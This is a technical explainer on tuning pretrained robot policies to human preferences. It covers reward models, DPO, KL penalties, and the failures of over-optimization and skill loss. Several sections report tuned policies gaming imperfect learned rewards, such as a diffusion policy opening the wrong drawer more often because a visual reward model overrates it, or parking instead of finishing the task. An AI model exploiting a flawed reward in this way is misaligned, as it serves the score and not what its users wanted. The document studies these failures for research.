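# Over-optimization and skill loss when pretrained robot policies are tuned to human preferences

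## How a robot policy is tuned to preferences, and two ways it can fail

A robot policy is a neural network that turns input from a robot's cameras and other sensors into movements. Engineers usually train one by imitation: people steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrated movements. The resulting network, called the base policy, can do the task the way the demonstrators did it, but the robot's user may want it done differently. *PrefPI* (2026), a study of how to steer such policies, gives typical examples, such as a user who wants the robot to move faster, follow a different path, or leave the objects in a different arrangement.

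Preference tuning trains the base policy further, using judgments about which behavior is better, to produce the tuned policy. Training may use these judgments directly, as comparisons, labels or corrections, or indirectly, through a second network trained on them. The term "preference signal" covers all of these.

Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *FDPP*. Their simulated robot, guided by an overhead camera, moves a round pusher over a table to push a T-shaped block onto a marked target. The base policy could already do this. They then required the pusher to stay out of an area at the bottom right of the table, a requirement the demonstrations had not met. The requirement does not cover the block. A person who sets it assumes that the block will still reach the target, but whether it does depends on how the tuning works.

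### What the policies take in and put out

The policy in this example is a diffusion policy, a design introduced by Chi, Xu and colleagues in *Diffusion Policy* (2023). It takes the last few observations and returns a short sequence of future actions. The sequence starts as random numbers. A network estimates the noise in it, part of that estimate is subtracted, and the process repeats until the sequence is clean. The robot carries out some of these actions, and then the policy runs again on new observations.

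Because the random start differs each time, one policy can behave differently in the same situation. Chi and colleagues show this on the same block-pushing task, where the pusher goes around the block on the left in some runs and on the right in others, but stays on one side throughout each run. Each of these clusters of behavior is a mode of the policy's distribution.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a larger kind of policy built on a model that already handles images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns seven numbers that control the arm. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and the model outputs the bin as a token, just as a language model outputs a piece of a word. π0, one of the models compared in *Bridging the Semantic-Action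 Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025), instead produces continuous actions by flow matching, a method related to diffusion.

Tuning methods use the probability of an action under the policy, which is easier to compute for some designs than others. A model that outputs tokens gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of all the actions in a run. A diffusion policy produces samples, and the probability of a finished action sequence has no simple formula, so tuning formulas that are exact in theory often become approximations or bounds. Chen, Jha and colleagues work around the missing formula by treating each noise-removing step as a separate decision, since each step follows a normal distribution.

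### Tuning through a reward model

One method uses a reward model, a network that scores behavior. Engineers run the base policy and record samples of its behavior. A person compares pairs of samples and marks the better one in each pair, or marks the two as equal. In the block-pushing case, each sample is a single moment, so the person is effectively comparing two positions of the pusher. The engineers then train the reward model so that its scores match the person's choices.

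The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two behaviors, it sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three gives 95%. Training minimizes −log P over the choices that people actually made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a comparison carries no information about whether either behavior was any good. A person who picks the better of two failures supplies exactly the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two successes.

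Reinforcement learning then does the tuning. The robot acts, the reward model scores the result, and training makes the actions behind high scores more probable. Left to itself this would carry the policy to wherever the scores are highest, including to behavior unlike anything in the comparisons, for which the reward model still returns a number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason for adding a penalty on distance from the base policy: the penalty keeps training in the region where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety in what the policy does. With τ for a trajectory, meaning the full record of observations and actions in one run, the objective becomes

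maximize E[r(τ)] − β KL(tuned || base).

The first term is the average score over the tuned policy's own runs. The KL divergence is the average, over the same runs, of log[tuned(τ)/base(τ)]. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The penalty weight β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective.

This objective has an exact solution:

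best(τ) = base(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is short. Written in terms of this distribution, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(tuned || best). The first part does not depend on the tuned policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when tuned and best coincide. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls the solution a "reward-tilted reference", which is a fair picture: take the base policy, multiply the probability of every run by exp(r/β), and rescale.

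An invented example shows what β does. Suppose the base policy goes around the block on the right, through the forbidden corner, in 80% of runs and on the left in 20%, and suppose the left route scores 1 and the right route 0. The best policy goes left in 22% of runs with β = 10, 40% with β = 1, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. Lowering β moves the policy further from the base policy and toward the higher-scoring route, even if the scores are wrong. A route that the base policy never takes stays at zero for any β, because tuning only multiplies the base policy's probabilities. A similar problem arises in practice. The hard case in *PrefPI* is a behavior so unlikely under the starting policy that it may never appear in the first batch of runs, in which case no comparison in that round can favor it.

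In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) infer from the same formula that under weak optimization (a large β), an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average over all the base policy's runs, even if the outcome is bad. In the example, there could be a rare third behavior in which the pusher drifts left and never touches the block, but still scores 0.6. Because the overall average is near 0.2, weak optimization would make this useless behavior more common, along with the proper detour. Under strong optimization, the result depends instead on which behavior the reward model scores highest. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first-order description when training adjusts a whole diffusion policy, because such training also creates behavior that the base policy did not have.

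The weight β can change during training. Lambert reports that the first project to tune language models this way set a target distance and used a controller to raise β when the model drifted past it and lower β when the model fell short. Later projects mostly returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty.

### Tuning on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the closed-form solution backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

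r(τ) = β log[best(τ)/base(τ)] + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and for two runs from the same starting point Z is the same, so it cancels. That leaves

P(A over B) = σ( β log[best(A)/base(A)] − β log[best(B)/base(B)] ).

Now put the policy in training where "best" stands and fit it to the recorded choices, with A the preferred run and B the rejected one in each pair:

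DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log[tuned(A)/base(A)] − β log[tuned(B)/base(B)] ) ].

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred run and lowers that of the rejected run. The push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, with each run scored by β log[tuned/base]. This score is a reward, so DPO still has one, but it is implicit in the policy.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adapts the loss to robots by applying it to whole trajectories of a VLA. The log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, which any model that outputs tokens can supply. In each round, the method samples new runs, ranks them, pairs each of the top few with each of the bottom few, and trains on those pairs. The ranking is automatic and doesn't rely on people watching videos. It combines cost functions that a language model wrote for each stage of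 the task, the policy's own probability for the run, and a check of whether the task succeeded. Changing the cost functions can aim the tuning at safety, efficiency or task success.

For diffusion policies, the loss needs the approximations mentioned above. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) work out one version in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, and they cite avoiding the risk of an inaccurate reward model as an advantage of DPO. That seems only half right. DPO removes the reward model, but the preference pairs can also be wrong or leave out something the user cares about, and the policy learns those faults directly.

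### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and a penalty can use it in either direction. The objective above uses reverse KL, KL(tuned || base), which averages over what the tuned policy does. Forward KL, KL(base || tuned), averages over what the base policy does.

Return to the policy that goes right in 80% of runs and left in 20%. Suppose tuning removes the right-hand route altogether. The reverse KL is log(1/0.2), about 1.6. The forward KL is infinite, because the base policy often takes a route to which the tuned policy gives no chance at all. Now suppose instead that tuning keeps both routes in proportion but sends 10% of runs along a new route that the base policy never takes. This time the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is only about 0.1. In short, reverse KL punishes new behavior and forward KL punishes dropping old behavior. (Real policies seldom give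 anything a probability of exactly zero, so "infinite" means very large.)

Under reverse KL, the penalty for collapsing to a single mode is finite, and a moderate reward can outweigh it. The dropped mode contributes nothing to the sum, but the mode that receives its probability adds to the penalty, which is where the 1.6 in the example comes from. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, states that a policy can collapse this way without penalty, which is too strong if taken literally.

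Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the tuned policy, while estimating forward KL requires samples from the base policy. Since the base policy imitates the demonstrations, Shan and colleagues use the demonstrations in place of its samples. Their penalty then amounts to continued imitation alongside the preference training.

Whether a KL penalty is forward or reverse is not enough to predict how well a policy will keep its old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two directions in a small simulation with one bell curve for an old skill and another for a new task. They used forward and reverse KL to measure distance to the distribution that training aims for, whereas the penalties discussed here measure distance to the base policy. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old skill. For the same progress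 on the new task, the policy lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old skill under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two bell curves, it lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that the reward, the base policy and the strength of the penalty also help determine the target distribution, and that with a weak penalty both directions tend to concentrate it. Experiments are needed to show how the two penalties compare on robots.

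### Overrated behavior and decaying skills

Over-optimization means training so hard on an imperfect preference signal that the policy scores higher on the signal but does worse at what people wanted. It happens because the signal overrates some behavior, which training then makes common. Skill loss is a drop in the success rate of something the base policy could do, on the tuned task or on others. It can happen even if the signal overrates nothing, because a network stores its skills in shared weights and an update made for one purpose can disturb the rest. Training does not repair a disturbed skill unless it rewards that skill. The KL penalty only partly protects against this because it compares the tuned and base policies only in situations that training visits. If a robot trains only at the block-pushing table, the penalty does not directly limit changes to how it opens drawers.

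The two failures can easily occur together. Suppose the reward model in the corner case scores only the pusher's position. A pusher that sits at the left edge for the whole run scores as well as one that makes a detour and delivers the block. If training settles on sitting still, the reward model has overrated a useless behavior, and the robot has stopped doing its task. Both failures happen because the reward has no term for the block.

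Each failure can also occur without the other. Luo and colleagues tuned a policy to open a particular drawer. Task success rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often because the reward model scored those runs too highly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained OpenVLA to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers. Supervised training on examples involved no learned reward that could overrate a behavior, yet the policy got worse at the drawer tasks as it got better at picking up the can. A more accurate reward model would have helped with the wrong-drawer problem, but not with this loss of skill.

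No single metric can capture all of this. The preference signal's own score is the least useful, because over-optimization raises it by definition. The preference has to be measured independently of that signal, for example by counting the runs in which the pusher enters the corner. Success on the tuned task needs a separate count, because a pusher that never moves would also never enter the corner. If runs have a step limit, a few extra failures may come from the preference itself rather than from skill loss, because a detour takes time.

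Success on other tasks is the easiest measurement to leave out, since it means testing the robot on tasks the tuning wasn't meant to change. For language models, Chen, Razin and colleagues define the drop in success on a set of tasks outside the training as the success rate before tuning minus the rate after, averaged over the tasks. They report this drop beside the gain on the trained task. The same definition applies directly to robot policies. The result depends on which tasks are in the set, and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a large pretrained policy could do too many things before tuning to test them all.

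## When the preference reward leaves out the task

Chen and colleagues trained a reward for the block-pushing robot that scores the pusher's position and has no term for the block. The tuned policy still delivered the block in nine out of ten runs. That skill came from the base policy, and the KL penalty was the only part of the training objective that helped preserve it.

### From labeled states to a tuned policy

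Chen and colleagues drew random pairs of single states from runs of the base policy, and a person labeled 1,024 pairs for each reward model. The loss excludes pairs labeled as ties.

People can judge single states quickly because anyone can see whether the pusher is in the corner. But a label on a single state can't express that a position is fine as long as the block arrives. Even if the block is visible in the image, labels based on the pusher's position contain no information about the block beyond accidental correlations.

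A diffusion policy outputs a sequence of actions, so the scores have to be added up over the states that the robot passes through while carrying the sequence out:

r(S, A) = r̂(s₁) + r̂(s₂) + … + r̂(s_T),

where S is the recent observations, A the action sequence, r̂ the learned score of one state and T the number of actions in the sequence.

Reinforcement learning then treats each denoising step as a decision. The policy takes in the observations, the number of the denoising step and a partly cleaned action sequence, and its "action" is a slightly cleaner sequence. The reward is zero until the sequence is clean, when it becomes r(S, A). Training makes each denoising step more probable if the finished sequence scored well. Chen and colleagues use 50 steps and update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change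 the probability of an action.

In their equations, this decision process ends when the action sequence does, so a sequence loses no reward for knocking the block into a position from which the next sequence can't recover. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) instead joins the denoising steps of a whole episode into one long chain, so that a reward at the end can be credited to actions near the beginning. It also uses the original task's reward. Chen and colleagues say they need a KL penalty because their reward comes from a new preference, which may have little to do with the task.

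Since a finished action sequence has no simple probability formula, Chen and colleagues replace the exact KL divergence with an upper bound that Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, derived for models that turn text into images. Write Aᵏ for the action sequence with k denoising steps still to go, so that A⁰ is the finished one. Then

KL(tuned(A⁰|S) || base(A⁰|S)) ≤ Σₖ E[ KL(tuned(Aᵏ⁻¹|Aᵏ, S) || base(Aᵏ⁻¹|Aᵏ, S)) ],

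with the sum over all denoising steps and the average over the tuned policy's own samples. The proof compares complete denoising records instead of finished sequences. Discarding the intermediate steps can only bring two distributions closer together, so the divergence between records is at least as large as the divergence between finished sequences. The probability of a record is a product over steps, its logarithm is a sum, and the initial noise cancels because both policies draw it from the same distribution. That leaves the right-hand side. Each term is easy to compute: both policies use a normal distribution with the same variance σₖ², so the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σₖ².

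The objective is therefore

maximize E[r(S, A)] − β Σₖ E[ KL(tuned(Aᵏ⁻¹|Aᵏ, S) || base(Aᵏ⁻¹|Aᵏ, S)) ].

Chen and colleagues call the weight on the divergence α and put a plus sign in front of it. Because they maximize the objective, a plus sign would reward the policy for moving away from the base policy, and a larger weight would push it further. They found the opposite in their experiments. Fan and colleagues minimize the negative reward plus the divergence, where the plus sign is correct, so the sign in Chen and colleagues' version looks like a copying error.

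Because of the bound, the penalty increases with any change along the denoising path, even one that leads to the same final actions. It also measures the change in the actions regardless of their effect on the task, so a push that misses the block by a centimeter may add very little divergence.

### Two tasks and three preferences

Besides a policy for block pushing, known as Push-T, Chen and colleagues tuned one for a simulated seven-joint arm that stacks a red block on a green one. For stacking, the person labeled pairs by either the horizontal distance between the blocks' centers or the angle between their edges, preferring the smaller value.

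| Preference | Preference measure, before → after | Success | Average run length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: keep out of the corner | runs entering it: 100% → 0% | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 |
| Stacking: center the blocks | final offset: 3.91 → 0.94 cm | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 |
| Stacking: align the blocks | final angle: 33.0° → 21.2° | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 |

The figures for the corner need correcting. The paper gives the percentage of runs that enter the area as 0 before tuning and 100 after, which would mean that tuning made every run break the rule. But according to the accompanying text, the tuned pusher takes another route to avoid the area. Either the columns are swapped or the numbers are the percentage of runs that stay out. In both cases, every run entered the corner before tuning and none did afterwards.

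Under the closed-form optimum, tuning only reweights runs that the base policy already produces, and here none of those runs avoided the corner. But the tuning worked on short action sequences, and every run had parts that lay outside the corner. Training could favor those parts, and the network could join them into a full route that the base policy had never produced.

A Push-T run succeeds if it covers at least 90% of the target within 200 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate and longer runs to the detour, and the run lengths are consistent with this. If the reported average includes failed runs and each of those lasted the full 200 steps, the average successful run doubled from about 55 steps before tuning to about 111 after. The paper doesn't separate runs that failed for lack of time from runs in which the pusher had stopped working toward the target.

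In stacking, a red block near the center of the green one is less likely to fall off, so a reward for centering indirectly rewards stacking, even though it has no term for success. Chen and colleagues explain the higher success rates this way. They also say that tuning shortened the runs under both stacking preferences, but by their own figures the runs became longer under the centering preference.

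These changes in success rate are all too small to be strong evidence of a real effect. The paper does not report how many evaluation runs each policy had. If it was 50, which would fit the even percentages, successes on Push-T fell from 49 to 45, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The stacking gains would be even weaker evidence. The preference measures changed far more clearly than the success rates. All the results come from simulation, on two tasks.

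### Loosening the penalty

Gradually lowering the penalty weight is a better test of what preserves the skill. Chen and colleagues repeated the Push-T tuning with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. At the largest weights, the tuned policy hardly differed from the base policy. As the weight fell, the pusher followed the learned reward more closely, and at small weights success at delivering the block dropped sharply. They say the policy over-fit to the reward and forgot the original task because "the original objective is not included in the reward function." For the two stacking preferences, they found no such simple relation between the weight and success, which makes sense if the reward there already favors good stacks.

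An inaccurate reward model does not seem to explain the failure, though the map of the learned reward allows only a partial check. The reward is correctly low inside the forbidden area and high on the opposite side. It stays near zero in places the sampled runs never visited. Nothing in the loss fixes the score there, so those values are a matter of luck and don't show that the places are neutral, but at least there is no false peak to attract the pusher. Fitting the same labels more accurately would not have made the reward account for the block.

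In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) found a similar trade-off with a method that has no reward model. They used a variant of direct preference optimization to tune a diffusion policy to pass obstacles on the left, with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed. With the weight β set to 1, the policy kept its old behavior. With very small values, its movements became less smooth and it ran into obstacles. A value of 0.1 worked best. The best weight in one setup is a poor guide to the best weight in another, because it depends on the scale of the reward and on how the method computes the divergence. Chen and colleagues list automatic tuning of such settings as future work.

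### A worked illustration

Invented numbers show why no setting of β may be satisfactory. Suppose a base policy has three kinds of run:

- A: it succeeds by the disliked route, with probability 0.70 and reward 0.
- B: it succeeds by a detour, with probability 0.20 and reward 1.
- C: it stays in the liked area and fails, with probability 0.10 and reward 2.

The failure scores highest because the reward is summed over positions, so a pusher that stays in the best place gets more reward than one that has to leave it to move the block. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling gives the first four rows below. In the last two rows, every successful run gets 2 extra points of reward.

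| Setting | A: disliked route | B: detour | C: failure | Success | Average preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| β = 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.62 |
| β = 1, success bonus 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.5, success bonus 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

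Without the bonus, the preference score keeps rising as β is lowered to 0.5, while success falls from 0.90 to 0.29. The detour, which the user wants, does not exceed 27% at any β. Its share first grows as the robot takes the disliked route less often, then shrinks as the robot fails more often. A user who watched only the disliked route would see it drop from 70% to 9% and conclude that the tuning had gone well.

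At β = 1 the bonus brings success back to 0.93, but the disliked route also goes back up from 0.35 to 0.52. A and B both succeed, so both receive the bonus, and the ratio of A to B stays at 3.5 · exp(−1/β). At β = 1 the disliked route therefore remains more common than the detour, however large the bonus is. The bonus does give the detour the highest total reward, so weakening the restraint by lowering β now improves both success and style, as the last row shows. This requires a bonus larger than 1, the margin by which failing outscores the detour. With a bonus of 0.5, a low enough β would still lead to failure.

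Push-T did much better than the illustration, with no runs through the corner and 90% success. Its reward evidently did not favor parking as heavily at the weight Chen and colleagues chose. But success dropped at small weights, which suggests that the reward also favored parking to some degree.

### Closeness as a stand-in for the task

There is an argument that a KL penalty already contains the missing task reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, split the penalty into its parts. With a for an action and s for a state, the reward per step becomes

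r(s, a) + β log base(a|s) − β log tuned(a|s).

The middle term rewards actions that are likely under the base policy, and the last term rewards variety. If the base policy is itself optimal for some task reward plus a variety bonus with the same weight β, the probability it gives each action grows exponentially with that action's value for the task, so the logarithm of the probability recovers the value. Tuning with the KL penalty would then optimize the preference and the hidden task reward together.

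A policy that imitates people only partly meets this condition. Its probabilities reflect how often the demonstrators did something, which can be a matter of habit as much as quality. In the illustration at β = 1, the middle term favors the disliked route over the detour by log 3.5, about 1.25 points, although both complete the task equally well. It favors the detour over the failure by only log 2, about 0.7 points, less than the one point by which failing outscores the detour. The term does little to protect a rare way of succeeding, which is a problem when that is the way people prefer.

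Wang and colleagues used simulated walking robots to test how well staying close to the base policy substitutes for the original task reward. Each base policy had learned to move forward and was then tuned with a hand-written extra reward. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, was rewarded for keeping one joint of its hind leg near a fixed angle, the one-legged Hopper for hopping higher, and the four-legged Ant for moving sideways. The table gives the reward on the original task after each kind of tuning.

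| Robot | Base policy | Extra reward alone | Extra reward and KL penalty | Extra reward and true task reward | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,897 | −1,150 | 5,776 | 6,011 | 0.135 |
| Hopper | 3,689 | 2,224 | 2,400 | 3,669 | 0.001 |
| Ant | 4,581 | 726 | 369 | 3,543 | 0.0001 |

The penalty preserved almost all of HalfCheetah's running, helped Hopper only a little and did not help Ant. With the true task reward, all three kept most or all of their original performance. The extra reward was a known formula, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the losses.

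The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL penalties. Wang and colleagues set each weight equal to the variety bonus used in training the base policy, as their theory requires, which made the penalty strong for HalfCheetah and tiny for Ant. They also tried weighting the middle term separately, and a weight of 0.01 raised the original-task reward to 2,952 for Hopper and 1,341 for Ant. The weak penalty therefore explains part of the failure, but even with the stronger version, results were still far below those with the true task reward. These are walking robots, so the effect sizes may not carry over to manipulation.

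### Putting the task back into the reward

If success can be detected during training, the obvious remedy is to reward it as well. This is often easy in simulation. Chen and colleagues used automatic success tests for evaluation on both of their tasks, and could in principle have added them to the reward. On a real robot, every run has to be judged by a person, a sensor or a trained classifier, and each new task needs its own test. That removes some of the appeal of preference tuning, which is supposed to spare people from writing reward functions.

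A success reward also arrives late. The decision process in Chen and colleagues' method ends after each action sequence, so a reward for delivering the block would reach only the last sequence, not the earlier ones that steered the block toward the target. Rewarding the earlier sequences would require a decision process that spans the whole episode or a dense measure of progress, such as the distance between block and target. Training over whole episodes is harder because many actions share the credit for one result.

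The designer also has to decide how many points a success is worth, which is hard because the scores of a learned reward have no natural unit. If the bonus is too small, a failed run can still score higher than a successful one. A large bonus is safer for the task, but in practice it can make the preference matter too little, since most of the variation in reward then comes from whether a run succeeded and little from how.

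Zhang and colleagues rank runs by task success, stage costs and the probability the policy assigns to each run. In one simulator, the vision-language-action model tuned with all three terms succeeded in 43.1% of runs on average. Removing the success term lowered this to 34.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other two. Using success alone, by preferring a random successful run to a random failed one, gave 34.6%. In that experiment, at least, the success check and the other scores supplied different information.

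They also varied the preference while keeping the success term in the reward, which shows how much a preference can lower success even when the reward includes the task. In simulation, the base policy had collisions in 66.5% of runs and succeeded in 27.5%. The version tuned for safety had collisions in 46.0% and succeeded in 37.0%, while the version tuned for task completion had collisions in 59.5% and succeeded in 42.5%. Both did better than the base policy, but the safety version's success rate was 5.5 points lower than the task version's. Because the base policy failed so often, tuning had plenty of room to improve success, which can hide a loss caused by the preference. On Push-T, the base policy already succeeded in 98% of runs, so there was almost no room for improvement.

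Success labels can also filter the training data. *PrefPI*, which uses the method of Chen and colleagues as a baseline, trains the policy in two modes. One learns from the runs the user liked best in the latest batch, and the other from all the successful runs collected so far. When the robot acts, the method combines the two modes and exaggerates the difference between them. This avoids having to choose a reward value for success, but someone or something still has to label each run as a success or a failure. The filter also applies only to the second mode, so the first can still learn from a failed run that the user liked.

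A constraint is another way to avoid the exchange rate. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, a system that maximizes the task reward while keeping the expected cost of unsafe behavior below a set budget. For Push-T, this would mean delivering the block as often as possible while holding the average time in the corner below a limit. Treating the preference as a limit suits a rule such as "stay out of this area" better than a matter of degree such as "place the blocks more neatly". Training usually enforces the limit with a multiplier on the cost that rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls when it does not. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that the multiplier can oscillate, that the outcome is sensitive to the training settings, and that the limit holds only for the expected total cost. A policy can therefore respect the limit on average and still drive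 through the corner in some runs.

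## When the learned reward overrates the wrong behavior

The block-pushing reward scored the pusher's position correctly but had no term for the block. A reward model trained to evaluate the whole task may still give high scores to runs that do the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues studied this problem in visual reward models, which score a run from camera frames and a written instruction. Such a model could replace the person who watches every run and marks it as a success or failure.

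Their main experiments use two of these models. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer* by training a vision-language model with four billion parameters on about a million videos, mostly of robots. For each frame, it returns a progress value between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. It was also trained to predict which of two videos carries out an instruction better. When the two videos show different tasks, the one showing the wrong task gets a progress target of zero. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the *RoboReward* models to grade the end of a run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Robot datasets contain few failures, so the team made some from successful runs by cutting videos short and by having language models write new instructions that the same video would fail or only partly meet.

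Both models score success or progress at a task, not whether the robot worked the way a particular user likes. The mechanism Luo and colleagues found depends only on which runs get high scores, so a learned reward for a user's preferred style could fail in the same way. None of the experiments below tested such a reward.

### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A run counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and fails the requested task. The count is based on the drawer positions recorded by the simulator, so errors in the reward model can't affect it.

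The base policy, a diffusion policy trained by imitation, succeeded in only 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues tuned all 252 million weights of its denoising network with PPO, using 5,040 practice runs each time. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames. For comparison, they repeated the tuning with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

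| Reward used in tuning | Repetitions | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change with the true-completion reward is within the margin of error. With Robometer, both success and wrong-object failures rose in each of the five repetitions. Three more repetitions per reward gave similar results, and across all eight, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than true completion (p = 0.0002). The task, base policy and training algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

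The Robometer policy opened the right drawer in about 27% of runs instead of 17%, but it also opened the wrong one in about 25%, which the success rate alone would not show.

Most of the new wrong-object failures came from runs that had failed in some other way before tuning. Luo and colleagues compared runs from the same 512 starting conditions before and after tuning a second base policy, which had already had some training against learned rewards. Over five repetitions, 189 runs went from other failures to wrong-object failures, and 45 went from successes to wrong-object failures. Another 302 went from other failures to successes.

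The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for the base policy and 120 for each reward. The base policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the true-completion policies in 10.0%. Their success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The Robometer policies clearly opened the wrong drawer more often than the true-completion policies, but the size of the 14.2-point gap is uncertain (95% interval of about 4 to 25 points). It is unclear from these trials which reward led to more success.

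### Why both outcomes grow together

The explanation starts from the closed-form optimum, in which tuning multiplies the probability of each run by exp(r/β). Adding up over all the runs with a given outcome c gives

p_tuned(c) = p_base(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)],

with both averages taken over the base policy's runs. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

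p_tuned(c) ≈ p_base(c) · [1 + (E[r | c] − E[r]) / β].

As stated earlier, weak optimization makes an outcome c more common if its mean reward, E[r | c], is above the mean over all runs, E[r], and less common if it is below.

On the base policy's runs, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all runs together 0.32. The remaining 69% of runs, which mostly made little progress with either drawer, must have averaged about 0.18. Successes were 0.32 above the overall average and wrong-object failures 0.29 above it, so the formula predicts that both grow at nearly the same relative rate. Opening the wrong drawer could become more common even though Robometer scored it slightly below opening the right one, because the wrong drawer still scored far above opening neither. RoboReward-8B's scores are consistent with this explanation, averaging 0.95 for both outcomes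 and 0.79 for all runs (on a scale from 0 to 1).

In principle, the growth in wrong-object failures could stop by itself. As tuning removes the low-scoring failures, the average Robometer score rises, and wrong-object failures should start to decline once that average passes their own score of 0.61. In this training, the average rose only from 0.32 to about 0.46.

To test the formula, Luo and colleagues reweighted the base policy's 512 runs until their average score had risen as much as it did in real training. For Robometer, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight repetitions, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, which is unsurprising because tuning the whole network also creates new behavior.

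Luo and colleagues did not compare KL penalty weights in these experiments, so they did not directly test whether a stronger penalty would have helped. They did measure how far the second base policy had moved at several points in training.

| Training rounds | KL divergence per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
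| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The improvement and the harm both grew at every step, so a stronger KL penalty would presumably reduce both by keeping the policy near the top of the table. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the harm here came from the direction it moved. When Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on true outcomes, the policy moved slightly further, to 2.38, with 15.5 points more success and no increase in wrong-object failures.

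### A good accuracy figure that hides a bad one

Before using a reward model, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Robometer reached 0.850 on the base policy's runs, which looks good enough to train on.

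That figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed runs, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others. Against the others, successes had an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-object failures it was 0.539, barely better than chance. Weighting by the shares of the two groups recovers the total:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Easy failures made up 83% of the total, so they largely determined the result. In the study of the second base policy, the AUROC over all runs was still 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.372, meaning that Robometer usually scored runs that opened the wrong drawer above successful ones. Of the 16 highest-scoring runs, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

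Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero, so the scores do depend on the kind of task described. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer should have scored low, but they averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for runs that had opened the top drawer. RoboReward-8B showed the same error, averaging 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top, so neither model matched the words "top" and "middle" to the right drawers.

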